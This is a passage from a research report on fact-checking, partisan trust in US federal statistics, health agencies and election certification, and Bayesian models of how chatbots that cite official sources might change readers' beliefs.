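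Researchers know much less about lasting effects. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French paper on how people respond to fake news, reports that most research measures the short-term effect of a single fact-check and that long-term studies are scarce. Corrections can also make people more suspicious of true information, as *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found in experiments on fact-checks and similar measures in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

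Evidence from real platforms is encouraging but hard to interpret. Meta reports that at least 53% of European users who are about to share labelled content stop when they see the warning, according to *Fact-checking works* (2024) by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es. Some of them might have stopped anyway, and the figure doesn't measure what they believed. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* describes a French study that compared claims checked by the news agency AFP with similar claims it had left unchecked. Engagement fell after a fact-check, but Facebook also shows posts to fewer people once a fact-checker rates them false, so part of the fall could come from reduced distribution rather than changed beliefs.

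Trust doesn't guarantee that a correction will change behaviour, either. Carson and colleagues (2023) showed 8,235 Australians a fact-check of disinformation about a former prime minister. About a third said they would probably engage with the false post even though they trusted the fact-check.

### When the correction disappears

On January 7, 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme. For eight years, independent organisations had rated posts, and Meta had labelled the false ones and shown them to fewer people. Sanders and Catalanello (2025) reported in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* that Meta would instead use a system like X's Community Notes, in which users write the corrections.

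Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. In *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact* (Sanders, 2025), PolitiFact's editor-in-chief replied that she didn't recognise the censorious programme he described. Meta's decision to drop fact-checkers also threatened their income, because Meta was their largest funder worldwide, according to Boston University's *Americans Expect Social Media Content Moderation* (2025).

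Republican voters had not clearly asked for this. In Rand and Martel's poll later that month, 65% of Republicans said that social media companies should try to reduce harmfully misleading content, and only 11% wanted to leave fact-checking to users alone. Horne and Craig (2025), in *Despite Meta Ending Its Third-Party Fact-Checking Program*, also found broad support for fact-checkers, though less among conservatives. However, Axios' *America's fact fight fades* (2025) reported that enthusiasm for policing false information had declined in both parties over two years.

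Pressure from politicians is a more convincing explanation. Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told Poynter that she had seen no sign that Meta was unhappy with the programme, but many signs of political hostility, including attacks by the Republican congressman Jim Jordan. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* likewise reads Meta's decision as deal-making with political leaders. Stray and Sneider (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, agree that the motive was political, but argue that the programme never achieved much trust or scale.

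CivicScience's *Meta's content policy changes draw mixed reaction* reports that 19% of Meta's users said the content policy changes made them more likely to use its platforms, while 25% said less likely. Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to expect to use them more. These are only stated intentions, but they suggest that a company could attract some distrustful users by removing corrections that would have worked on them.

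## Who trusts official statistics and government information?

Few Americans in either party strongly trust what the federal government tells them, and each party tends to trust it more when its own side holds the presidency. By contrast, Republicans have for years distrusted fact-checkers more than Democrats have. This evidence comes from American polls and may not apply elsewhere.

### Two polls that seem to disagree

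In March 2026, the survey firm SSRS (2026) found that 53% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats tended to trust federal statistics, compared with 39% of independents. AP-NORC's poll for USAFacts that summer found wider partisan gaps. *Six in 10 Americans don’t trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reported that 61% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans had low trust in federal information about the budget. For information about crime, the figures were 60% and 32%.

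Chance can explain only part of the difference between the polls. Each interviewed just over 1,000 adults, and AP-NORC's margin of error was 6.4 points for Republicans and 6.0 for Democrats. The gap between two groups is less certain than the figure for either one:

margin for the gap = √(6.4² + 6.0²) ≈ 9 points

The true gap therefore probably lies between 19 and 37 points on crime, and between 10 and 28 on the budget. If a third of SSRS's respondents belonged to each party, its margin for the gap would be about 8 points, so its result would be consistent with anything from an 11-point Republican lead to a 5-point Democratic one. That range barely overlaps with the range for the budget and doesn't overlap with the range for crime.

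The time between the polls probably had little effect on their results. In the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* (2026), 48% to 51% of adults tended to trust federal statistics from December 2025 to April 2026, and 51% did in September.

But the two polls asked very different questions. According to SSRS's *The Public's Views on the Value of Federal Statistics* (2026), the firm gave the unemployment rate, the population count and obesity figures as examples, then asked whether people tended to trust federal statistics or tended not to. AP-NORC asked how much people trusted "information from the federal government" on each topic, and offered five answers. Someone with "a moderate amount" of trust would have to choose one of SSRS's two answers, but wouldn't count as having low trust in AP-NORC's poll.

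AP-NORC's wording also covers much more than statistics. A Democrat who hears "information from the federal government" about crime might think of a speech by Donald Trump. People probably think of politicians less often when they hear "federal statistics." Other answers from the same people in the AP-NORC poll, given on the same scale, fit this explanation.

| Source and topic | Democrats with low trust | Republicans with low trust | Gap in points |
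|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government, on crime | 60% | 32% | 28 |
| Federal government, on the budget | 61% | 42% | 19 |
| Federal agencies, on the government in general | 58% | 49% | 9 |
| Federal government, on vaccines | about 60% | about 60% | about 0 |

When the question named agencies, the gap between the parties shrank to about the margin of error. Trust also depends on the topic, since majorities of both parties had low trust in federal information about vaccines.

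The online pollster YouGov found a much wider gap between the parties only weeks before SSRS's March poll. In YouGov's poll, 67% of Republicans but only 22% of Democrats trusted data on the economy "reported" by the federal government, compared with 50% of Democrats in SSRS's poll. Wording may not fully explain the difference, because YouGov's respondents had signed up to its panel themselves, while SSRS recruited people from a random sample of addresses.

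Another survey makes the near-tie between the parties in SSRS's poll look less certain. The American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025) reports a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, that asked almost the same question as SSRS. In June 2025, NORC found that 69% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans tended to trust federal statistics. The same month, SSRS (2025) found that 57% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did.

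The order of the questions is one possible reason. SSRS first asked how much confidence people had in the federal government, and 61% of Democrats had very little or none. That question may have made them think of Trump before they answered the one about statistics. NORC also counted people who lean towards a party as members of it, which can change a party's average.

Many people have no firm opinion about federal statistics. In NORC's surveys, 42% of adults said they weren't familiar with federal statistical agencies, and 47% neither agreed nor disagreed that the agencies' statistics are generally accurate. A question's wording can easily sway people without a firm opinion, so a single poll is weak evidence of how large the partisan gap is. Changes over time in answers to the same question are more informative.

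### The gap moves with the presidency

Several times since 2019, AP-NORC has asked people the same question about how much they trust what federal agencies tell them about the government. The table shows the share of each party with at least a moderate amount of trust.

| Year | President | Republicans | Democrats | Party with more trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Trump | 48% | 56% | Democrats, by 8 points |
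| 2024 | Biden | 26% | 72% | Democrats, by 46 points |
| 2026 | Trump | 49% | 41% | Republicans, by 8 points |

Republicans have returned to their 2020 level of trust, while Democrats have fallen well below theirs. Questions about particular topics show a similar swing. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders report that Democrats were somewhat less trusting than Republicans during Trump's first term, and that a much wider gap first appeared under Biden. Pew Research Center (2025) found that views of the Justice Department and the FBI also changed direction after Trump returned to office, with Republicans becoming more positive and Democrats more negative.

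One AP-NORC slide wrongly describes the 2024 and 2026 figures as the share with "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust. The press release from AP-NORC (2026) correctly includes people with moderate trust in those figures. However, the widely quoted fall in trust in federal agencies, from 18% to 11%, counts only people with strong trust. That share fell from 30% to 12% among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans, from 8% to 9%. Democrats account for nearly all of the fall, and the two parties are now only three points apart. Republicans did become more trusting, but mostly by moving from low to moderate trust.

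Independents don't follow this pattern. The share of independents with at least moderate trust in agencies was 35% in 2020, 37% in 2024 and 41% in 2026. They were the least trusting group in both SSRS polls. Even if Republicans and Democrats both trusted a source, many independents might still not.

Distrust has also grown in ways that a change of president can't explain. Trump was president in both 2019 and 2026, yet AP-NORC found that the share of adults with low trust in federal information about crime rose from 35% to 46% between those years. The share with low trust in information about the budget rose from 43% to 53%.

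Some of the Democrats' distrust may be a reasonable response to changes inside the government. The American Statistical Association reported in 2026 that all 13 federal statistical agencies had lost staff since January 2025, and that six had lost at least a third of their workforce. Only six of the 13 had a permanent head. Supporters of either party could reasonably worry about the figures after such news, but staff cuts can't explain why Republicans became more trusting. In YouGov's polls, the share of Republicans who considered the official count of violent crimes untrustworthy fell from 48% to 27% in about a year.

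Partisans also disagree about which way the figures are wrong. YouGov found that 62% of Democrats, compared with 26% of Republicans, believed the government underestimates unemployment. The numbers for inflation were similar. Democrats seem to suspect that official figures make the economy look better than it is under a president they oppose.

Many people distinguish between the president and the staff who produce the information. In AP-NORC's poll, 55% of adults said the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence on federal information, including 63% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. Only 26% said the same about the beliefs of federal agency employees. That gives some support to USAFacts' argument that career statisticians are a good reason to trust the data, although people may worry that the president can overrule them.

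### Trust in the CDC

The longest series of trust figures by party here is for the CDC. Since 2020, KFF, a health policy research organisation, has measured the share of people with at least a fair amount of trust in the agency's information.

| Date | President | Topic | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Trump | Coronavirus | 85% | 90% | not given |
| September 2023 | Biden | Vaccines | 63% | 40% | 88% |
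| Spring 2025 | Trump | Vaccines | 59% | 51% | 70% |
| September 2025 | Trump | Vaccines | 50% | 39% | 64% |
| January 2026 | Trump | Vaccines | 47% | 43% | 55% |
| Mid-2026 | Trump | Health in general | 51% | 49% | 58% |

The January figures and the 2023 Democratic figure come from KFF (2026), and the 2020 figures come from a separate KFF news release. WYDaily (2025) and Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years* reported the two 2025 polls. The latest poll, from KFF, asked about health information in general. Hamel and Kearney (2026), in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust*, note that KFF's wording has changed over time, so the rise from 47% to 51% isn't good evidence of a recovery.

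The change of president explains some of the movement. Between September 2023 and spring 2025, trust fell by 18 points among Democrats and rose by 11 among Republicans. But the Republican gain had disappeared by September 2025, with Trump still in office. Republican trust has never come close to returning to its 2020 level of 90%, from before the disputes over COVID-19 vaccines. In mid-2026, 64% of Republicans trusted Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, for health information, but only 49% trusted the CDC, which he oversees.

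Democrats were probably reacting to the agency's advice as well as to the president. In January 2026, after the CDC had changed its web page on vaccines and autism, the administration finished cutting the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Kennedy predicted that the new schedule would rebuild trust. In a KFF survey, 53% of people who had heard about the change said it made them trust federal health agencies less, while 14% said it made them trust the agencies more. Among those who had heard about it, 80% of Democrats said they trusted the agencies less, and about half of Republicans said it made no difference.

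People may lose trust in official recommendations faster than in official statistics. A change of leadership can alter guidance more visibly than it alters a statistic. In a poll run with Harvard researchers, the de Beaumont Foundation (2026) found that Democrats' trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34% in one year. According to SSRS, the poll began on March 19, 2026, the same day as the survey in which half of Democrats tended to trust federal statistics. The comparison is rough because the two polls used different questions.

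Gillian SteelFisher, who directs Harvard's opinion research programme, told PBS that trust in public health institutions had dropped before, but not so far so quickly. It is too early to know whether a Democratic president would reverse the fall. If Republicans then lost trust again, the two parties could alternate in distrusting the same agency.

### The dismissal of the statistics commissioner

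A president's treatment of an agency can give people a reason to doubt its figures. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. The same day, Trump ordered the dismissal of its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025) notes that she was in the middle of a fixed four-year term.

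Jacobson (2025) reported for PolitiFact, in *Trump’s baseless ‘manipulated’ data claim in firing BLS chief Erika McEntarfer follows*, that Trump called McEntarfer a "Biden Political Appointee". Joe Biden had nominated her and the Senate confirmed her. According to The Washington Times (2025), Trump described the numbers as "rigged" but said he fired her mainly for the bureau's performance under Biden. His chief example was an overestimate of 818,000 jobs, which the bureau corrected in August 2024.

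Revisions that large are a fair reason to question the bureau's methods, but they aren't evidence that anyone manipulated the figures. The 2024 correction was bad news for the Democrats less than three months before a presidential election, so it fits poorly with the claim that the bureau favoured them. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the commissioner has no role in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release.

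In a YouGov poll that month, which gave respondents Trump's reason for the dismissal, 46% were unsure whether it was justified, 36% said it was unjustified and 18% said it was justified. Among Democrats, 64% called it unjustified and 3% justified.

NORC's surveys are the best source on trust before and after. The figures below are the shares of respondents who tended to trust federal statistics in 2025.

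| Group | Late June | Late August | Late September |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 55% | 52% |
| Democrats | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| Republicans | 47% | 53% | 46% |
| Independents | 46% | 40% | 39% |

None of these changes between June and September is statistically significant. If opinion had stayed the same, chance would produce a change as large as the one for all adults about one time in nine.

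A separate question shows a clearer fall. The share who agreed that federal statistics are generally accurate dropped from 40% in June to 32% in September, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. But it was 36% in late July, just before the dismissal, and 39% in late August. If the dismissal had reduced confidence, some of the fall should have appeared in the August survey. The effect may have been delayed, or something else may have caused the September fall.

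SSRS's polls were further apart, in June 2025 and March 2026. Overall trust in federal statistics fell from 53% to 47%. The share of Democrats who agreed that the people working for statistical agencies are honest and professional fell from 53% to 41%, while the Republican share stayed at 34%. The drop among Democrats fits a fear that Trump would replace independent officials with loyal ones. But the government shutdown and the staff losses came in the same period, so SSRS's figures don't isolate the effect of the dismissal.

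Trust in federal statistics held fairly steady, even after the president publicly called some of them rigged. The American Statistical Association estimated that 51% of adults tended to trust them in September 2026, compared with a revised estimate of 55% in June 2025. The difference isn't statistically significant.

### Are election results safer ground?

A chatbot could cite certified election results, but many people don't have high trust in them. Before the 2026 midterms, AP-NORC asked how much people trusted several sources to provide accurate information about the outcome. Only 34% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in government certifications, down from 40% in 2024.

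Among Democrats, 44% had strong trust in certifications, down from 65% in 2024. Among Republicans the figure was 29%, slightly higher than in 2024, which left a partisan gap of 15 points. Strong trust stayed low among Republicans even with their own president in office. Trump's repeated claims of mass fraud in the 2020 election are a likely reason, since they concern the vote count itself and don't depend on who runs the federal government now.

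The fall among Democrats is more surprising, because state and local officials, not the president, certify elections. But 45% of adults were extremely or very concerned that the federal government would pressure state officials to change how they certify or report results, and 46% that it would tamper with the results. Democrats may therefore have lost trust in certification without losing trust in their local election office.

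These results suggest that event records may not escape partisan distrust. YouGov found a similar problem with a simpler fact, the number of people who vote in national elections. The share of Americans who considered the official count trustworthy fell from 43% in March 2025 to 30% a year later.

There are two reasons not to be too pessimistic. More people strongly trusted certification than any other source on AP-NORC's list, including national news organisations (30%) and AI-powered search results (15%). A chatbot that stopped citing certified results would have to use a source that even fewer people trust. AP-NORC also asked the question in July and August, months before there was a result to certify. Some people who distrust certification in general may accept a particular result, especially if their candidate wins.

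Elections are also unusually contested. A roll-call vote takes place in public, and members can object if the clerk records their votes wrongly. People may well trust that record more than a certified election result, but these polls didn't cover roll-call votes.

### Trust in data and trust in agencies

The best polling evidence for citing official records is that Americans say they value data. AP-NORC asked adults how likely they were to consider information factual if it had each of 12 characteristics. "Based in data" came first, with 60% extremely or very likely to consider such information factual. That share has barely changed since 2019, while the share who say the same about information verified by federal agencies has dropped.

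| Characteristic of the information | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Based in data | 62% | 60% |
| Verified by scientists | 53% | 49% |
| Verified by an academic institution | 41% | 39% |
| From a nonpartisan source | 39% | 39% |
| Verified by federal agencies | 29% | 19% |
| Verified by an AI bot or agent | not asked | 9% |

In an anchored answer, an AI system presents data and names the agency it came from. AP-NORC didn't ask about that combination, so its poll doesn't show whether readers would respond more to the data or to the agency's name.

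The 60% is also easy to overrate, because few people object to data in the abstract and respondents may have imagined data they already trusted. When AP-NORC asked about actual sources, only 11% strongly trusted federal agencies. USAFacts points out that trust in these agencies has fallen seven points since 2024, the largest drop among 15 sources. Democrats account for most of that drop, and they may still like data while doubting the government that now publishes it.

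Most adults still support the work of statistical agencies. In SSRS's 2026 poll, 72% said the government should keep collecting federal statistics regardless of politics, and 70% said public officials need them to make good decisions. Majorities of both parties agreed. These figures had hardly changed since 2025, even though trust had fallen. People can consider official statistics necessary and still suspect that the current ones are wrong.

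Official sources are still relevant despite low trust. AP-NORC found that 62% of adults had ever used a federal website to look something up, though a measure of whether people have ever done something can't fall quickly. When checking election news, only 3% of adults said they would go to a federal agency first, compared with 37% who would start with an internet search and 4% who would ask an AI chatbot. So most people who come across an official record while checking the news will probably reach it through another service.

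Showing how an agency produces its figures might help people trust them. In AP-NORC's poll, 71% said that an explanation of how information was gathered was extremely or very important in judging whether it was factual. NORC's *Understanding Federal Data Use to Inform Investments in Federal Statistics* (2026) found that 73% of people who use federal data at least four times a year tend to trust it, compared with 51% of other adults. NORC suggests that familiarity with the agencies' methods may build trust, but frequent users are also better educated than average, and people who already trust the data have more reason to use it.

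## What do these trust gaps predict for AI that cites official sources?

Citing an official record should help most with people who trust the agency but doubt the chatbot, and hardly at all with people who distrust the agency. This prediction comes from a simple formula for how much a message should change someone's mind, based on how honest they think its source is. Party loyalty complicates the prediction, because some people may judge a source by whether its message favors their party. Experiments on corrections suggest that distrustful people are easier to persuade than the formula predicts.

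### Why the source of a message matters

People can learn facts from a source they distrust and still reject its conclusion. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students the same articles on four disputed topics under different source names. They attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (trusted by 94% of the students) or the Soviet newspaper Pravda (trusted by 1%).

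Across the four topics, students moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was credible and 6.6% when it wasn't. (Net means after subtracting students who moved the other way.) Yet their scores on a quiz about the facts were almost the same, at 84.0% and 81.5%. The opinion results come from only 61 students, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain.

*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) explains that a source's credibility depends on whether the audience sees it as both expert and trustworthy. A reader could think the Bureau of Labor Statistics employs excellent economists and still suspect that political appointees alter their results.

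In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia and McCubbins modeled a voter who must choose between two options and hears advice from a speaker who may be lying. The voter isn't sure what the speaker knows or wants, but can have reason to believe even a stranger if someone may verify the statement, if lying carries a penalty, or if the speaker has visibly made a substantial effort. Lupia and McCubbins rejected the common assumption that trust depends mainly on the speaker's character.

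Official statistics do fairly well by these standards, because agencies publish their methods and outsiders can compare the results with other data. But these safeguards only build trust if readers know about them and believe they still work. Someone who thinks a president fired a statistics commissioner over an unwelcome number may conclude that officials now risk being punished for reporting honestly.

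### A formula for trust

The standard rule for revising a belief comes from Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, states it in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The prior odds are a person's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are their odds afterwards. When the evidence is a source's word, the rule becomes:

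posterior odds = prior odds × *h* / *f*

Here *h* is the chance that the source affirms the claim if it is true, and *f* is the chance that the source affirms it if it is false. Both are the reader's own estimates.

Suppose an agency reports that unemployment fell over the past year (the numbers here are invented). Before the report, two readers each put the chance of a fall at 0.40, so their prior odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The first reader trusts the agency. She thinks it would report a fall 95% of the time if unemployment had fallen and 5% of the time if it hadn't, so *h*/*f* is 19 and her belief rises to 0.93. The second reader thinks those rates are 80% and 60%, so his *h*/*f* is only 1.33 and his belief rises to 0.47.

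If the distrustful reader is right about the agency, 0.47 is the correct answer, so he isn't being stubborn. When a source would say the same thing whether or not it was true, *h* equals *f*, and the source's statement shouldn't change how likely he thinks the claim is.

### Protecting a party identity

Kahan offers a different explanation, politically motivated reasoning, in which people unconsciously give more weight to evidence that fits the beliefs of a group they belong to. They do this more to keep their standing in the group than to be accurate. Kahan argues that this can be rational for the individual, because one person's opinion about climate change has no real effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends and neighbours can hurt that person's standing with them.

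In one experiment he describes, participants read about a highly qualified scientist and rated whether the scientist was an expert. The researchers varied only the scientist's position on a disputed risk, such as global warming. Participants were much more likely to call the scientist an expert when that position matched the usual view among people with their cultural outlook. In another experiment, people watched a film of a protest that some believed was against abortion and others believed was for gay rights. People with the same outlook disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at passers-by when they thought they were watching different protests.

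If this is how partisans read official statistics, they might doubt an agency because they dislike its figures. A loyal Republican might criticize the unemployment survey when the rate falls under a Democratic president and forget the objection when it falls under a Republican one, and a Democrat could do the reverse. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, found evidence against the idea that conservatives are especially prone to motivated reasoning.

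### Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

Suppose a Republican accepts the 2026 unemployment figures and a Democrat doubts them. They may honestly disagree about whether the agency is still independent, or each may believe what suits their party. Their survey answers would look the same either way. Druckman and McGrath argue that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change has this problem. Researchers often assume everyone should find scientists credible, and treat anyone who rejects a scientific report as biased.

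Political scientists who use Bayes' theorem had made a similar objection earlier. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, pointed out that the theorem lets people start with different beliefs and trust a source to different degrees. To show bias, a researcher would have to find two people who were equally uncertain and trusted the source equally, yet responded differently. Bullock (2009) went further, concluding that partisan disagreement is never clear evidence of bias.

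Kahan accepts part of this objection and illustrates it with two imaginary people. Daphne, a Democrat, thinks there is a 33% chance that humans are the main cause of climate change, while Rita, a Republican, thinks there is a 1% chance. Both read a study and agree that it should triple the odds, which raises Daphne's estimate to 60% and Rita's to 3%. A pollster who asked whether they accepted human-caused climate change would now find a partisan difference that wasn't there before, even though both treated the evidence the same way.

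*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* uses a natural mathematical model of people who want both to be accurate and to reach a preferred conclusion. In this model, every such person has an unbiased counterpart who would hold the same beliefs after any piece of evidence. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to the same news therefore can't reveal their motives.

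Randomised experiments don't automatically solve this. Many attribute the same information to different parties, or describe the same study as reaching opposite conclusions. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that these changes affect more than people's motivation. A party label, for example, may also change how reliable the information seems.

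Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this difficulty by asking about 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime and immigration. For each question, participants chose a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying the true answer was higher or lower, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. An unbiased person who thought both answers equally likely would learn nothing about the source from the message. Yet participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be from the truthful source, which shows motivated reasoning, though the effect is moderate.

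Whether party loyalty distorts how people read arguments may also depend on what they are doing. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) showed Americans real ballot proposals, with party endorsements either before or after the arguments. The order of information shouldn't affect an unbiased person's final opinion. The endorsements had a large effect, but the order made no detectable difference, so there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read the arguments.

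In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari told participants to argue for or against a proposal. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to support the proposal if they had to argue for it than against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Looking up the unemployment rate is more like reading than debating, so motivated reasoning may matter less there than in a political argument with a chatbot.

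*Bayesian or biased?* found that more analytic people ended up closer to an unbiased benchmark. This is also evidence against Kahan's account, and against some researchers' expectation that people who reason well are better at defending their party's beliefs.

The formula is useful under either explanation, because *h* and *f* can describe how a motivated reader treats a source as well as what an unbiased reader thinks of it. But the remedies differ. Evidence that an agency is honest could persuade someone who doubts its honesty, but it would do little for someone who rejects the figure because it helps the other party. That person might accept the figure if its source or form didn't threaten their side.

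### Adding a chatbot

A chatbot gives the reader a second source to judge. Suppose the reader thinks it passes on the official record faithfully with probability *r*. The rest of the time it ignores the record and affirms the claim with probability *s*, whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, the chatbot affirms it with probability *rh* + (1 − *r*)*s*. If the claim is false, *f* replaces *h*. The likelihood ratio becomes:

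[*rh* + (1 − *r*)*s*] / [*rf* + (1 − *r*)*s*]

The table continues the illustration, with *s* at 0.5. Both readers start at 0.40.

| Reader | *h* | *f* | Belief if *r* = 0.6 | Belief if *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the agency | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Distrusts the agency | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Raising *r* from 0.6 to 1 adds 24 points to the trusting reader's belief but only 2 to the distrustful reader's, so the gap between them grows from 24 points to 46. If one party trusts an agency much more than the other does, better citations could leave both parties better informed while moving their beliefs further apart.

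In this model, *r* is the reader's opinion of the chatbot. A direct connection to an agency's database makes answers more accurate, but it raises *r* only if the reader knows about it and believes it works. A visible link can help because the reader can open it and check the answer.

Suspicion of political slant changes *s*. If the trusting reader thinks a chatbot ignoring the record would affirm this claim 90% of the time because it favours the president's party, her belief reaches 0.61 instead of 0.69. A faithful citation would remove that doubt, since *s* has no effect when *r* is 1.

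### Five predictions

1. Anchoring helps people who trust the record but doubt the machine. They have the most to gain from a higher *r*, and there seem to be plenty of them. In AP-NORC's poll on election results, strong trust was 19 points higher for government certifications than for AI search results, so at least 19% of adults strongly trusted the record without strongly trusting the AI.

2. Anchoring does little for people who distrust the record. Even a chatbot that never misquotes the agency can't take the distrustful reader beyond 0.47. Only a change in what he thinks of the agency could do that, and a developer can't bring it about by improving the chatbot's citations.

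3. The doubting party changes with the presidency. Supporters of the president's party will tend to think the government's agencies are honest, and they also have more reason to welcome good economic news. Gerber and Green cite research from 1983 showing that people rated the economy more highly when they supported the president, so this is not new. The same chatbot, citing the same agency, could therefore appeal to Democrats under one president and to Republicans under the next.

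Distrustful readers will probably doubt mainly the figures that make the government look good. Suppose the agency in the illustration reports that unemployment did not fall. The distrustful reader expects that report 20% of the time if unemployment fell and 40% of the time if it didn't. He therefore lowers his estimate of the chance that it fell from 40% to 25%, a change of 15 points, compared with 7 when the agency reported a fall. Bad news for the president is more convincing to him because he doesn't think the agency would invent it.

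This prediction shouldn't apply to every source or voter. Republicans have distrusted fact-checkers under presidents of both parties, and independents' trust in agencies has changed little when the presidency has switched parties.

4. Event records and raw figures fare better than guidance. Even someone who distrusts Congress might doubt that a false roll-call record would survive. If the distrustful reader put *h* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.20 for a roll call, his belief would rise from 0.40 to 0.76. Official statistics are harder to check, so they should fall somewhere between event records and guidance.

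Guidance should fare worst because it combines beliefs with preferences, and Gerber and Green warn against confusing the two. The formula covers only beliefs, so a reader could reject a recommendation while accepting every fact behind it.

Some British evidence suggests that clear proof of an event can overcome party loyalty. *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) studied Partygate, the scandal over government parties during COVID-19 restrictions. A video emerged unexpectedly while a national survey was under way, and even the governing party's supporters then rated the government's performance lower. But people could watch the video for themselves, whereas they have to trust whoever compiled an official record. Americans already divide by party over certified election results, for example.

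5. An AI that always defers acquires its sources' partisan reputation. When *r* is 1, the chatbot drops out of the formula and only the reader's opinion of the agency remains. That is good for a chatbot whose readers trust the agency more than they trust the AI, but bad for one whose readers think the AI has sound judgment of its own.

Suppose the distrustful reader thinks that a chatbot judging for itself would affirm 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If he thought it ignored the agency, its answer would raise his belief in a claim from 0.40 to 0.73. If he thought it copied the agency 60% of the time, his belief would rise only to 0.55. If he thought it always copied the agency, his belief would rise only to 0.47, so anchoring makes the answer less convincing to him.

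The damage can build up, because people also judge a source by what it says. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people revise their view of a source's reliability based on how expected its claims are. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that the agency is as honest as the trusting reader thinks, and a 50% chance that it is as dishonest as the distrustful one thinks. When the agency affirms a claim that she considers only 40% likely, her estimate of the chance that it is honest falls to 38%. A chatbot that repeated all the agency's claims would share that loss of trust.

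### The rival prediction

Research on corrections is more hopeful, because it finds that beliefs move even where stated trust is low. In Martel and Rand's research, warning labels had about half their usual effect on belief among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers. In the illustration, the distrustful reader moves 7 points and the trusting reader 53, so the distrustful reader moves roughly an eighth as much. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the illustration's inputs may well exaggerate how much distrust matters.

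The FBI crime figures that corrected Trump supporters' beliefs in 2016 support the same conclusion, as does newer evidence about chatbots. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, leaving most of it intact.

One explanation is that stated trust in an agency doesn't reliably indicate the *f* a reader would assign to a particular figure. The result is sensitive to *f*. If the distrustful reader kept *h* at 0.80 but lowered *f* from 0.60 to 0.40, his belief would reach 0.57, and with *f* at 0.20 it would reach 0.73.

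Another is that many people have only a vague idea of the right figure. Gerber and Green give a version of Bayes' theorem that works for numerical estimates:

new estimate = old estimate + (reported figure − old estimate) × *u* / (*u* + *v*)

Here *u* is the reader's uncertainty about their own estimate and *v* is their uncertainty about the report, both measured as variances. Suppose a reader guesses that unemployment is 6% and a chatbot cites an official rate of 4%. If *u* and *v* are equal, the reader's estimate falls to 5%. A confident reader, with *v* nine times as large as *u*, moves only to 5.8%. But someone who is mostly guessing, with *u* four times as large as *v*, moves to 4.4%, even if they have a low opinion of the agency. Distrust should therefore weaken the effect of citations most on questions where people already have firm opinions.

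The effect of a source can also fade. Four weeks after the Yale students read their articles, Hovland and Weiss found that the net shift in opinion had fallen to about 12% for credible sources and risen to about 14% for the others. The students still remembered much of the content but probably no longer connected it with the source. Hovland and Weiss suspected that reminding people of the source would bring back their doubts. A chatbot that names the agency in every answer might give people that reminder.

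An experiment could test the rival prediction against the prediction that anchoring does little for people who distrust the record. Researchers would measure people's trust in an agency, randomly give some of them an answer citing it, and compare how far trusting and distrustful people changed their minds. The rival prediction would be supported if distrustful people moved about half as far as trusting people, and weakened if they barely moved. The experiment would still leave out people who avoid the chatbot altogether, a limit Hovland and Weiss acknowledged in their study of a captive audience of students.

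## Do people see chatbots as politically biased?

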